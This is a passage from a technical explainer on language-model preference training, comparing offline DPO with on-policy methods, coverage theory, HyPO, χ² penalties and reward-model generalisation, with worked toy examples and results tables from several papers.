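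People almost always prefer the second response to the first. DPO can learn from enough such comparisons that exchanging half a unit of the first feature for half a unit of the second adds 4.5 to the reward. The third response exchanges a full unit, so the model assigns it a reward 4.5 higher than that of the second. The third response's probability rises to about 99%, while both responses in the data become less likely.

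In this setting, the preference data need to cover the features that determine the reward, not the individual responses. DPO probably extrapolated to very short responses in the length tasks in a similar way.

But the generalisation may be wrong. Suppose the third response had a true reward of 0 because the second feature helps only in moderation. People would judge the first two responses the same way, so DPO would learn the same policy, which would now give the worst response 99% of the time. More comparisons between the first two responses could not reveal the mistake.

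Song and colleagues tested the favourable case with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 preference pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. Both DPO and an on-policy method made the best response more likely, even though it was not in the data, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely.

They then removed the shared features, gave each of 500 responses an unrelated reward, and supplied comparisons for only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although it had no information about their quality. This outcome must depend on the set-up. If every response had its own softmax score and all started out equally likely, plain gradient descent on the DPO loss would raise the preferred response's score in each pair, lower the other's by the same amount, and leave the unseen scores unchanged. The average probability of the unseen responses would then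 fall. This illustrates that the loss alone determines little about responses outside the data.

### Using new samples only to limit the KL

If the problem is that DPO doesn't control the reverse KL outside the dataset, a developer can add this control without adding a reward model. Song and colleagues do this in HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation). Each update combines the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of fixed pairs with a penalty on the reverse KL, which the algorithm estimates from the log-probability ratios of new responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no preference labels or reward scores.

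In the three-response example, this would expose the error. The faulty policy gives the third response about one time in ten, so a few dozen samples from it would almost certainly include that response, whereas a fixed dataset drawn from the reference policy would never include it. Once the response was sampled, training would strongly reduce its probability, because that probability is far higher under the faulty policy than under the reference.

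The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Song and colleagues averaged the results over three runs and used GPT-4 to judge win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

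The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO moved the larger model at least 1.3 nats per token from the reference on average. HyPO reduced this distance by about 29% and raised the win rate by six points. It also kept the KL lower when training continued for five epochs. HyPO did not use its new samples to identify better summaries, so the gain suggests that some of DPO's weakness in this task came from uncontrolled movement away from the reference.

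However, the published settings list only one β, 0.05, for both methods. A larger β might have given DPO some of the same benefit, although its effect would still have come only through the responses in the dataset.

On general conversation, the results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct were more modest. HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the untuned model. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Because HyPO has to generate extra samples, one epoch took about 18 hours, compared with three for DPO.

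HyPO's win rate on TL;DR was still lower than those published for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage does not explain the whole advantage of on-policy reinforcement learning. One of their hypotheses is that a separate reward model generalises better than DPO's implicit reward.

### Changing the penalty instead

A different approach, χ² preference optimisation from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), keeps training entirely offline but penalises large probability ratios more heavily. It adds the χ² divergence from the analysis of best-of-N to the usual KL penalty. This divergence equals $\tfrac12(C^{\pi}-1)$, where $C^{\pi}$ is a coverage coefficient.

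The derivation of DPO carries over with one change. Let $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Maximising the reward minus β times the combined penalty gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \ln z) + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt. The loss is therefore the DPO loss with $z + \ln z$ in place of $\ln z$. For large ratios, the extra $z$ dominates, so $z$ grows roughly in proportion to the reward gap instead of exponentially.

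A short calculation shows why the χ² part can weaken the coverage requirement. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of an estimated reward over the reference policy's output. Averaged over the responses of any policy $\pi$, the error is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. Suppose $\hat\pi$ maximises the estimated reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C^{\pi}$. Then its regret compared with a target $\pi$ satisfies

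$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\left(C^{\pi}-C^{\hat\pi}\right) + \epsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}} + \epsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}.$$

The last term is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}C^{\hat\pi} + \epsilon^2/(2\beta)$, so the coverage coefficient of the learned policy cancels. With $\beta = \epsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$, as in InferenceTimePessimism, the regret is at most $2\epsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. This bound requires the reference policy to cover only the chosen target, not every possible policy.

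A KL penalty alone doesn't allow this cancellation. If a policy puts 10% of its probability on a response that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference, its KL divergence from the reference is only 1.7 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about ten million.

Changing the loss formula does not by itself solve the three-response problem. The pairs still fix only one relationship between the first two responses, so many policies reach the same minimum, and some of them put probability on the third. The calculation above assumes that the learned policy maximises the penalised objective. In offline training, this holds only if the policy class or some other constraint rules out extreme ratios on unseen responses.

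The heavier penalty also limits the probability of rare good responses. In the one-in-a-thousand example with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum produces an excellent response 96% of the time, compared with only about 0.9% under the combined penalty. Raising that to 50% requires β of about 0.002, compared with 0.145 under KL alone. Such a small β is safe only if the reward estimate is very accurate for the rare responses, and a dataset that seldom contains them may not provide that accuracy.

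## How does on-policy sampling reach rare responses?

In each round of on-policy training, the current policy generates a batch of responses, a reward model scores them, and a gradient step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-N sampling has to find an excellent response in a single batch of samples from the reference policy, but on-policy training can approach one in stages. Each round only has to find responses somewhat better than the current policy's usual ones. The update makes those responses common, and the next round samples from the updated policy.

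### Ten tokens in three rounds

Suppose a response has ten tokens, and the reference policy makes each token good with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The reward is the share of good tokens. An average response has one good token. A response with all ten tokens good has probability $10^{-10}$, so best-of-N would need about 30 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding one.

Let $F(k)$ be the probability that a single response has at most $k$ good tokens. The best of $N$ draws has fewer than $k$ good tokens only when all $N$ draws do, so its expected number of good tokens is

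$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(1-F(k-1)^N\right).$$

For $N = 300$ this comes to about 4.4. We can instead split the 300 draws into three rounds of 100. In each round, we keep the best of the 100 responses for each of many prompts of the same kind, then set the policy's token probability to the average share of good tokens among the selected responses.

| Policy | Average good tokens | Probability of the all-good response | KL from the reference (nats) |
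|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.0 | 0.0000000001 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 3.9 | 0.00008 | 2.9 |
| After round 2 | 7.8 | 0.08 | 12.8 |
| After round 3 | 10.0 | over 0.999 | 23.0 |

The first round makes the all-good response almost 800,000 times as likely, even though it yields only 3.9 good tokens, compared with 4.4 from one search with 300 draws. After the second round, a batch of 100 draws will almost certainly contain that response, and the third round only has to select it.

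Smaller rounds use even fewer draws in total. Keeping the better of two responses and refitting 13 times gives about 9.9 good tokens with 26 draws per prompt. However, this takes more refits, which for a language model means more training.

Part of this gain comes from repetition alone. Suppose each round trains the policy to match best-of-100 exactly, using samples from the previous round's policy. After three rounds, the policy would be equivalent to best-of-1,000,000 from the reference policy. Its responses would average 7.3 good tokens, and about one in 10,000 would be all good. Five rounds would raise the probability of an all-good response to 63%, and a sixth would make it nearly certain. Those six rounds would take 600 draws per prompt, whereas best-of-N from the reference policy would need billions.

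The rest of the gain comes from the refit. The new policy treats the tokens as independent, so it can combine good tokens from different selected responses. This works less well for real text, where a token that is good in one answer may be wrong in another.

The loop's success also depends on the other assumptions. The reward gives partial credit. If only the all-good response scored above zero, the first 100 draws would almost certainly all score zero, selection would be random, and the policy would not change. The refit is exact because it averages many selections. A policy that copied a single winner from the first round would keep repeating that winner's six or so bad tokens. The scores are error-free, and there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty to a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would average only 2.3 good tokens, and going further would not improve the objective.

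The example also makes on-policy sampling look more necessary than it is. In most pairs of ordinary responses, the winner has more good tokens. An offline contrastive method could learn this from the first batch and extrapolate to all-good responses, as offline IPO seems to have done in Tajwar and colleagues' toy problem. On-policy sampling still has an advantage, because it tests the extrapolation during training. If several good tokens together made a bad response, the policy would start to produce such responses, and an accurate scorer would give them low scores. A fixed set of pairs with only one or two good tokens per response could not reveal the problem.

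The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* describes online preference optimisation as reshaping a model's behaviour more than broadly expanding it, because the method depends on what the learner produces. This description fits a single round of the example. Over several rounds, however, reshaping can lead to a response that the reference policy would not have written in a billion attempts, as long as each intermediate step has a higher reward than the one before.

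### How fresh must the samples be?

Developers seldom draw a new batch for every gradient step, so Tajwar and colleagues varied how old the responses were when the policy trained on them. They sampled $B$ responses at a time, divided them into mini-batches of a fixed size $M$, and took one gradient step on each mini-batch. In the PPO experiments, $M$ was 64, so with $B = 64$ every step used responses from the current policy. With $B = 256$, the policy took four steps per batch, and the last step used responses from a version three updates old. Each response was used for only one step, so runs of equal length used the same number of responses and differed only in how old those responses were.

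The first experiments used on-policy best-of-N training on the toy problem. Training with smaller, more frequent batches (smaller $B$) was faster and reached a higher reward, both where the best responses were rare ($R_1$) and where they were close to the most likely responses under the reference policy ($R_2$). Stale samples did much less harm on $R_2$. The KL divergence between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the samples peaked at higher values when $B$ was larger, which confirms that $B$ measures staleness.

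The length tasks used a reward model trained on preference pairs instead of the exact reward. In Min Length, where the hand-crafted reward favours shorter responses, PPO with small batches produced shorter responses and raised the reward model's score faster. RWR and REINFORCE behaved similarly, apart from some unstable runs.

In Mode Length, where the best response is about as long as the reference model's usual one, using fresher samples made almost no difference to PPO, RWR or REINFORCE, and runs with the freshest samples were sometimes less stable. This comparison ties the value of on-policy sampling to how rare the best responses are. A policy that hardly needs to change stays similar to the one that generated its training samples, so old samples remain representative. The starting policy was also nearly optimal, which left little room for any method to increase the reward.

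Skew Length has the same true reward as Min Length, but most of its preference data consist of artificially shortened responses. Fresh samples helped again, and the gaps in the reward model's score were much larger than in Min Length. Since the true reward is the same, the larger gaps must come from the preference data and the reward model trained on them.

The last test used Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, where both RWR and REINFORCE reached a higher gold reward when $B$ was small. Freshness can therefore matter on more realistic data, but the test doesn't show that rarity was the reason, because Tajwar and colleagues did not measure reward-reference alignment for AlpacaFarm. They inferred that the best responses differ from what a reference model normally writes, because Singhal and others had found that preference labels usually favour much longer responses.

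### Using the same samples more than once

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers may want to take several gradient steps on each response. Tajwar and colleagues varied the number of steps, $T$, separately from the batch size. For RWR on the toy problem, larger values of $T$ generally slowed learning, although five steps worked better than two, and ten better than seven.

In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight steps per response as with one. On-policy best-of-N training improved when the number of steps per response, $T$, rose from one to two, but got worse when responses were reused heavily. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's safeguard, which limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed too much since sampling. Best-of-N training has no such limit, so each further step on an old response pulls the policy back towards the version that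 generated it, which hinders the search for better responses.

This explanation doesn't account for why the same safeguard failed to protect PPO from large stale batches. One possible reason, which the experiments don't test, is that a reused response contributes at least once while it is fresh. In a large batch, the policy may have changed so much by the time training reaches a response that the safeguard suppresses the response on its only use.

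The later paper *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also studies how fresh the responses are in DPO. A copy of the model writes the responses, and every $s$ training steps it takes the current model's weights. Training is fully on-policy when $s = 1$ and moves gradually towards the offline case as $s$ increases.

### Adding a negative gradient to fresh samples

On-policy sampling determines which responses the policy learns from, and the negative gradient determines how it learns from the poor ones. Tajwar and colleagues tested whether the two help each other by comparing on-policy IPO and DPO with their offline versions and with other on-policy methods.

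On-policy IPO uses both fresh samples and a negative gradient. For both rewards in the toy problem, it learned faster and reached a higher reward than offline IPO, which lacks fresh samples, and on-policy RWR, which lacks a negative gradient. In Min Length and Skew Length, on-policy DPO converged faster and to a better solution than offline DPO, PPO and on-policy supervised methods. In Mode Length, all of these methods performed about equally.

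Offline DPO had already come close to the ideal length in Min Length, so the on-policy version could mainly improve on its speed. There was more room for a better solution in Skew Length.

The squeezing effect may explain why the combination works. When one response dominates, penalising a rare response can also reduce the probability of an excellent but uncommon one, while penalising the dominant response increases that probability. A fixed dataset may contain many rejected responses that the policy would hardly ever write. Samples from the current policy are mostly common responses, so penalising the poor ones frees probability for better ones.

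Tajwar and colleagues also report that the running time of on-policy contrastive methods compared well with that of on-policy reinforcement learning, and even with that of offline contrastive training. The offline training could fail to find equally good solutions. They caution that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO. The length tasks have one simple, smoothly varying goal, which suits a loss that compares two responses at a time.

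### Testing explanations for the gap

None of these experiments shows which feature of on-policy data produces the benefit. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to identify it by ruling out explanations one at a time.

The experiment kept online and offline training as similar as possible. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabelled four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training applied the IPO loss to these labelled pairs. Online training used the same loss, but the current policy wrote the responses and a smaller preference model, trained on the same labelled pairs, chose the winner. Most policies had 770 million parameters. The larger preference model then judged each policy against a fixed, strong opponent.

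Tang and colleagues compared policies trained online and offline at equal KL divergence from the starting model, treating KL as a budget. Online training generally had the higher win rate at the same KL and a higher peak on all four datasets, with the clearest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. Both methods' win rates eventually fell as KL grew, a sign of reward over-optimisation. They pooled offline runs over several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths but used one setting for online training, which favoured the offline method. However, online training needs more computation, which KL does not measure.

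Online training may do better because it sees many more responses, written by a changing policy. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run and training a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the pairs helped little compared with the ordinary offline dataset, even though the responses and labels were the same as in the online run. On the chat dataset, however, the shuffled pairs brought offline training much closer to the online result.

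Moderate shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped significantly only beyond a certain point, so samples can be somewhat out of date. In Min Length, however, a lag of at most three updates slowed PPO, so there is probably no universal limit on how old samples can be. How far the policy moves in each update should matter more than the number of updates.

Offline training might perform poorly because mediocre policies wrote its data. A test of this explanation used pairs in which the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, wrote both responses. The large preference model labelled the pairs. Offline IPO on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, and its win rate remained low.

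In this experiment, the policy didn't learn to give excellent answers even though the dataset was full of them. Both answers in a pair were probably unlikely under the starting policy, and a contrastive loss can raise the probability of one relative to the other without making either likely. Tang and colleagues note that standard theory predicts an improvement on the policy that generated the data. They suspect that the prediction fails here because the theory assumes that the data-generating policy gives every possible response some probability.

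A separate preference model predicted the winner of a pair more accurately than the implicit reward of a same-sized policy did. Among the offline runs, however, a policy's accuracy had little correlation with the win rate of its responses.

The contrastive loss could explain the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair, which has no negative gradient. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, while on chat offline training did as well or slightly better. Unlike with IPO, however, offline training on the online pairs in shuffled order matched online training, so the order of the data didn't matter.

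A plausible reason is that supervised training pulls the policy towards a good response whatever the policy currently does, whereas the effect of a pair under a contrastive loss depends on how likely its responses currently are. The same pair can therefore help early in training and do harm later. If this is right, fresh samples matter most for losses with a negative gradient. The loss can't be the whole explanation, though, because fresh samples also helped RWR, which has no negative gradient, in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments.

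Online training still outperformed offline training for policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, larger policies trained on shuffled online pairs came closer to the online result. The gap for ordinary offline data also narrowed, but more slowly. This trend may not extend to today's models, because 11 billion parameters is small by current standards and the larger runs used smaller batches and fewer steps to save computation.

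Changing the data did help when Tang and colleagues built pairs from policies at different stages of online training. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs from an early and a late online policy, though both kinds contained a clear contrast in quality. The original dataset, which closely resembled the starting model's output, was also hard to improve on. Apparently, at least one response in each pair needs to be one the starting model is likely to generate.

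*CroCo* (2026), a method for preference tuning across languages, provides similar evidence. DPO improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings when it was trained on its own responses. With responses from another model, aya-3B, the gain was at most 1.7 points, and results were often flat or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. Switching from a 9-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one can change both the source and the quality of the responses, although the paper found the effect regardless of which model supplied the data.

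Tang and colleagues did not vary how likely the best responses were under the starting model, as they note when discussing Tajwar and colleagues. Their work therefore doesn't show that the gap grows as the best responses become rarer, though it does show that having the right responses in the dataset is often not enough.

### How coverage improves during training

A theory of the loop has to account for how the data change as the policy changes. In the one-in-a-thousand example, only a comparison between an excellent response and an ordinary one gives information about the value of excellence. If the policy gives excellent responses with probability $p$, a pair is mixed in this way with probability $2p(1-p)$.

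| Share of excellent responses | Mixed pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 50% | 500 |

An offline dataset sampled from the reference policy contains 2 mixed pairs per 1,000, no matter how many pairs the developer collects. With on-policy sampling, if training on the first batch raises the rate of the best responses to 1%, the next batch provides ten times as much information.

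Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this into a theorem. They study policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance of those features over the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Their coverage constant $C$ for a sampling policy $\pi$ and a target $\pi^*$ is the smallest number for which

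$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi).$$

The features that vary among the target's responses must also vary among the sampled ones, to within a factor of $C$. With a single feature, $C$ is its variance among the target's responses divided by its variance among the sampled ones. If that feature marks excellent responses in the one-in-a-thousand example and the target produces them half the time, $C$ is about 250.

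Suppose the feature in the ten-token problem is the share of good tokens, and each token is good with probability 0.9 under the target. The feature's variance is then the same as under the reference policy, where that probability is 0.1. The reference policy's coverage constant for this target is therefore 1, even though the all-good response is about 3.5 billion times as likely under the target as under the reference policy. Comparisons between responses with one and two good tokens already contain the needed information. Rare responses are therefore hard to learn about only if they differ from common ones in a feature that the common ones hardly ever show.

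The theorem compares how many labelled pairs each approach needs to bring the error in $\theta$ below $\varepsilon$. Let $R$ bound the distance between the parameters of the reference policy and the target, and let $C$ now be the worst coverage constant among policies within $R$ of the target. Leaving out constants, most logarithms and the number of features:

- any offline method that samples from the reference policy needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case;
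- on-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, with batches of about $C$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, whichever is larger.

With $C$ equal to a million, $R = 14$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the offline requirement is 100 million pairs and the on-policy requirement is about five batches of a million. The proof's constants are much larger, and one factor alone is about 2,800 under their usual scaling. So these figures illustrate how the two requirements scale and don't predict what a real model needs.

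The proof uses a region around the target that shrinks each round. If the current policy is within distance $r_k$ of the target, the error after the next update depends on the worst coverage constant inside that region. A large enough batch brings the policy closer to the target, where the worst constant is smaller, so the next batch of the same size produces a smaller error. In offline training, the error depends on the reference policy's poor coverage throughout.

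Both approaches still need roughly $C$ pairs before they learn anything useful. In the example, it takes about 500 pairs, on average, to get one mixed pair. On-policy sampling helps only after that, because it refines the policy with the policy's own samples instead of samples from a poor starting distribution. Kim and colleagues suggest drawing more samples early, when coverage is bad, and again at the end, when precision matters, with smaller batches in between.

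A proposed variant avoids the initial dependence on $C$ by drawing half of the training samples from a fixed distribution that deliberately covers every feature. In theory, two rounds would then be enough, whatever the value of $C$. A developer would have to know the relevant features and calculate this distribution over all prompts and responses in advance, which is straightforward for a small list of options but seems hard for free text.

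The theory assumes that every round uses fresh labels that follow the true preferences. If the judge has a consistent bias, the policy converges to the judge's preferences.

### Rounds of DPO in practice

Kim and colleagues used a fixed reward model to supply the labels in their experiments. On the TL;DR summarisation task, they compared five rounds of on-policy DPO on Pythia-1.4B with five epochs of offline DPO on the pairs from the first round. On-policy DPO made large gains in win rate and reward, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first epoch.

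They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

One on-policy round was no better than three epochs of offline DPO on fixed data. The advantage appeared with the second round, which is consistent with later batches being more informative. But each round also added new responses and new reward model scores, while offline DPO reused its original pairs. The paper doesn't report a control with three separate batches all sampled from the reference policy, which would show how much of the gain comes from improved coverage and how much from having more labelled pairs.

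An iterative method can also reach rare responses for a less interesting reason. Some methods penalise the distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference. If every round finds its exact optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/K$. In the one-in-a-thousand example, one round at $\beta = 0.5$ gives excellent responses a probability of 0.7%. Five rounds give them 96%, the same as a single round at $\beta = 0.1$. The moving reference has weakened the penalty, and better sampling had nothing to do with it. A comparison between iterative and offline training therefore needs to check which reference the penalty uses.

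Kim and colleagues warn that such a policy eventually collapses onto the single highest-scoring response. REBEL, a method of this type that fits the policy to differences in reward, peaked at a win rate of 43.8% in the third round of their chat experiment and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already fitted in earlier rounds kept improving and reached 44.1%. The difference is small but in the predicted direction.

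### How far on-policy methods move

Many policies can perform equally well on a task, and some are much closer to the reference model than others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy training tends to find the close ones, even without a KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues' theoretical argument covers rewards of 0 or 1. If a developer samples from a policy and keeps only the successes, the resulting distribution has the smallest reverse KL from the original policy of any distribution that always succeeds, because it preserves the relative odds of the successful responses. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy the model can represent, under conditions that include a convex set of available policies. In the one-in-a-thousand example, if only excellent responses count as successes, that policy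 is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. Supervised training towards one particular excellent response with a probability of one in a million would end up 13.8 nats away.

The theorem describes where training ends, so it assumes that the policy finds successful responses. It also shows that staying close to the reference policy can keep the best responses rare. Suppose ordinary successes have a total probability of 1% under the reference policy, and unusually elegant ones 0.001%. The closest successful policy gives an elegant response only about once in a thousand attempts. If the reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, it won't push on-policy training towards the rarer one.

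The experiments compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on a simulated robot task and, starting from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Both methods could learn the new task. GRPO left performance on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it, especially after training on mathematics.

A further test on the science questions separated on-policy sampling from the negative gradient:

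| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient | KL at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | smaller |
| Training on the policy's own correct answers | yes | no | smaller |
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | no | larger |
| SimPO, a contrastive method | no | yes | larger |

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the source of the responses mattered, not the negative gradient. This contradicts concurrent work by Lai and others, which attributed the lower forgetting to learning from negative examples. It is compatible with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that the negative gradient helps, because they looked mainly at how quickly and how much a method raises the reward, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues compared how far methods moved the model at similar accuracy.

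The offline methods in this test learned from external answers, and SimPO's incorrect examples came from another model. DPO on pairs from the reference policy might have stayed closer to that policy. Two further experiments support the idea that the training distribution matters more than the algorithm. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning preserved old skills just as well as reinforcement learning did. In a small image-classification problem, where the fully accurate solution closest to the starting model could be calculated, supervised training on that solution caused even less forgetting. On-policy sampling is therefore a convenient way to find a nearby solution, but a developer who already knew that solution could train on it directly.

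Across methods, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic function of the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image problem and 71% in the language-model experiments. Reverse KL, the direction in the theorem, explained 93% in the image problem. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on one task disrupts others, and they tested only models of moderate size.

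If the relationship holds more widely, training towards rarer responses probably also causes more loss of older skills. A policy that only gives responses from a set with total probability $p$ under the reference must have a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the reference. On-policy training can avoid going further than that, but the minimum rises by 2.3 nats each time the responses become ten times rarer.

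## Can a reward model trained on the same data guide the search?

On-policy training often beats offline DPO even when its reward model was trained on the same preference pairs, so new human judgements can't explain the gain. Processing a dataset can't increase the information it holds about something else (the data-processing inequality from information theory). Anything the reward model captures about people's preferences was therefore already in the pairs or in the language model it started from, and offline DPO uses both. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why training a reward model first still helps. They point out that sampling isn't necessary in principle, because someone with the reward model and unlimited computation could work out the best policy directly.

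### When the detour changes nothing

A policy can itself serve as a reward model if we score each response by its log-probability:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Swamy and colleagues call this a local reward model, because the score is a sum over tokens. An ordinary reward model, which reads the whole response and outputs one number, is global. If we ignore the reference policy, DPO fits a local reward model to the preference pairs.

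If local and global reward models can represent exactly the same functions, the same function fits the pairs best for both, and it equals $\ln\hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$. Offline training returns $\hat\pi$ directly. Reinforcement learning uses $\ln\hat\pi$ as the reward and maximises its expected value plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. The solution is proportional to $e^{\ln\hat\pi}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with a reference policy, provided the policy class contains the best-fitting policies.

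This equivalence holds whichever responses the preference pairs cover. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' coverage theorems because they assume a bounded reward model, while DPO's implicit reward is unbounded, so the two classes of function differ.

The theorem also leaves open which solution a training run will reach. It shows that the two methods have the same set of solutions, but that set can be large. If nobody has judged a response, the preference pairs don't determine its reward, just as they don't determine its probability under DPO, so two training runs can produce different policies. The theorem assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, which is hard when the best responses are rare.

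### One round of new samples

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation task to see how far practice departs from the theorem. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a new training pair. The loss and the other settings stayed the same. The policy generated all its summaries at the start, so "online" here means a single round of new samples.

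GPT-4o compared the generated summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The win rates below come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and cover three training runs per method.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
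| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model reached a win rate about six points higher than one epoch of offline DPO, with the same number of gradient steps. With the smaller model, an online round after offline DPO beat a second offline epoch by seven points. That round also improved the regularised likelihood objective, so the gain didn't show up only in GPT-4o's judgements.

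The reward model was good at sorting likely responses, but the experiment hardly tests whether it could lead a policy to unlikely ones, because the 25 summaries were sampled from the policy at temperature 0.1. That temperature raises each token's probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so a token half as likely as the top choice becomes about a thousand times less likely than that choice. The summaries therefore came from the responses the policy already favoured most.

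### Five other explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider five rival explanations before offering their own. They reject Tang and colleagues' view that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, but they don't test it experimentally. They argue that if a reward model trained on the old pairs labels the samples, it is unclear what the samples add.

They accept that poor control of the reverse KL contributes to offline DPO's weakness, but doubt that it explains the whole gap. HyPO, which adds that control, still falls short of full online methods, and SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. Their last argument, that both arms of the experiment used the same regulariser, is less convincing. Song and colleagues argued that the same loss controls the reverse KL less well on a fixed dataset than on the policy's own samples.

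Extra samples might instead make the optimisation easier even if they are redundant, as extra starting digits do in a sudoku. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the human pairs in TL;DR, which contain summaries from many policies, were replaced with pairs from the fine-tuned model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. If variety were the reason for the gap, the gap should have shrunk. Offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons, and adding an online round still raised this to 65.2%.

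The fifth explanation, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to Tajwar and colleagues, is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar responses. Their evidence supported it. They compared three kinds of 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on held-out preference pairs. The global model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, a local one without a reference policy 0.567, and DPO's implicit reward 0.526. The order was the same at 2.8 billion parameters, and also when each model picked the best of 25 summaries. The best-of-25 result is a useful check because, unlike likelihood, it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, only on their order. Swamy and colleagues still consider the explanation incomplete, because the global model was already better on familiar data and that needs explaining first.

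### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Their own explanation starts from the idea that solutions to many problems are easier to check than to find, which they call a generation-verification gap. If the rule behind people's preferences is simpler than the policy that satisfies it, and if neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the preference pairs may be enough to learn the rule but not the policy. Reinforcement learning would then use the rule to find the policy.

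A reward model can guide the search without any new information about preferences. It narrows the candidates to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO has to choose among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that likelihood training restricted to these policies would give the same result as RLHF, if the policy class can represent all of them. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction without first fitting a reward model.

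A policy can be more complicated than its reward because the right probability for a token depends on everything that might follow. Under the entropy-regularised objective, the best policy picks each next token with probability proportional to

$$\sum_{y \text{ continuing from that token}} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

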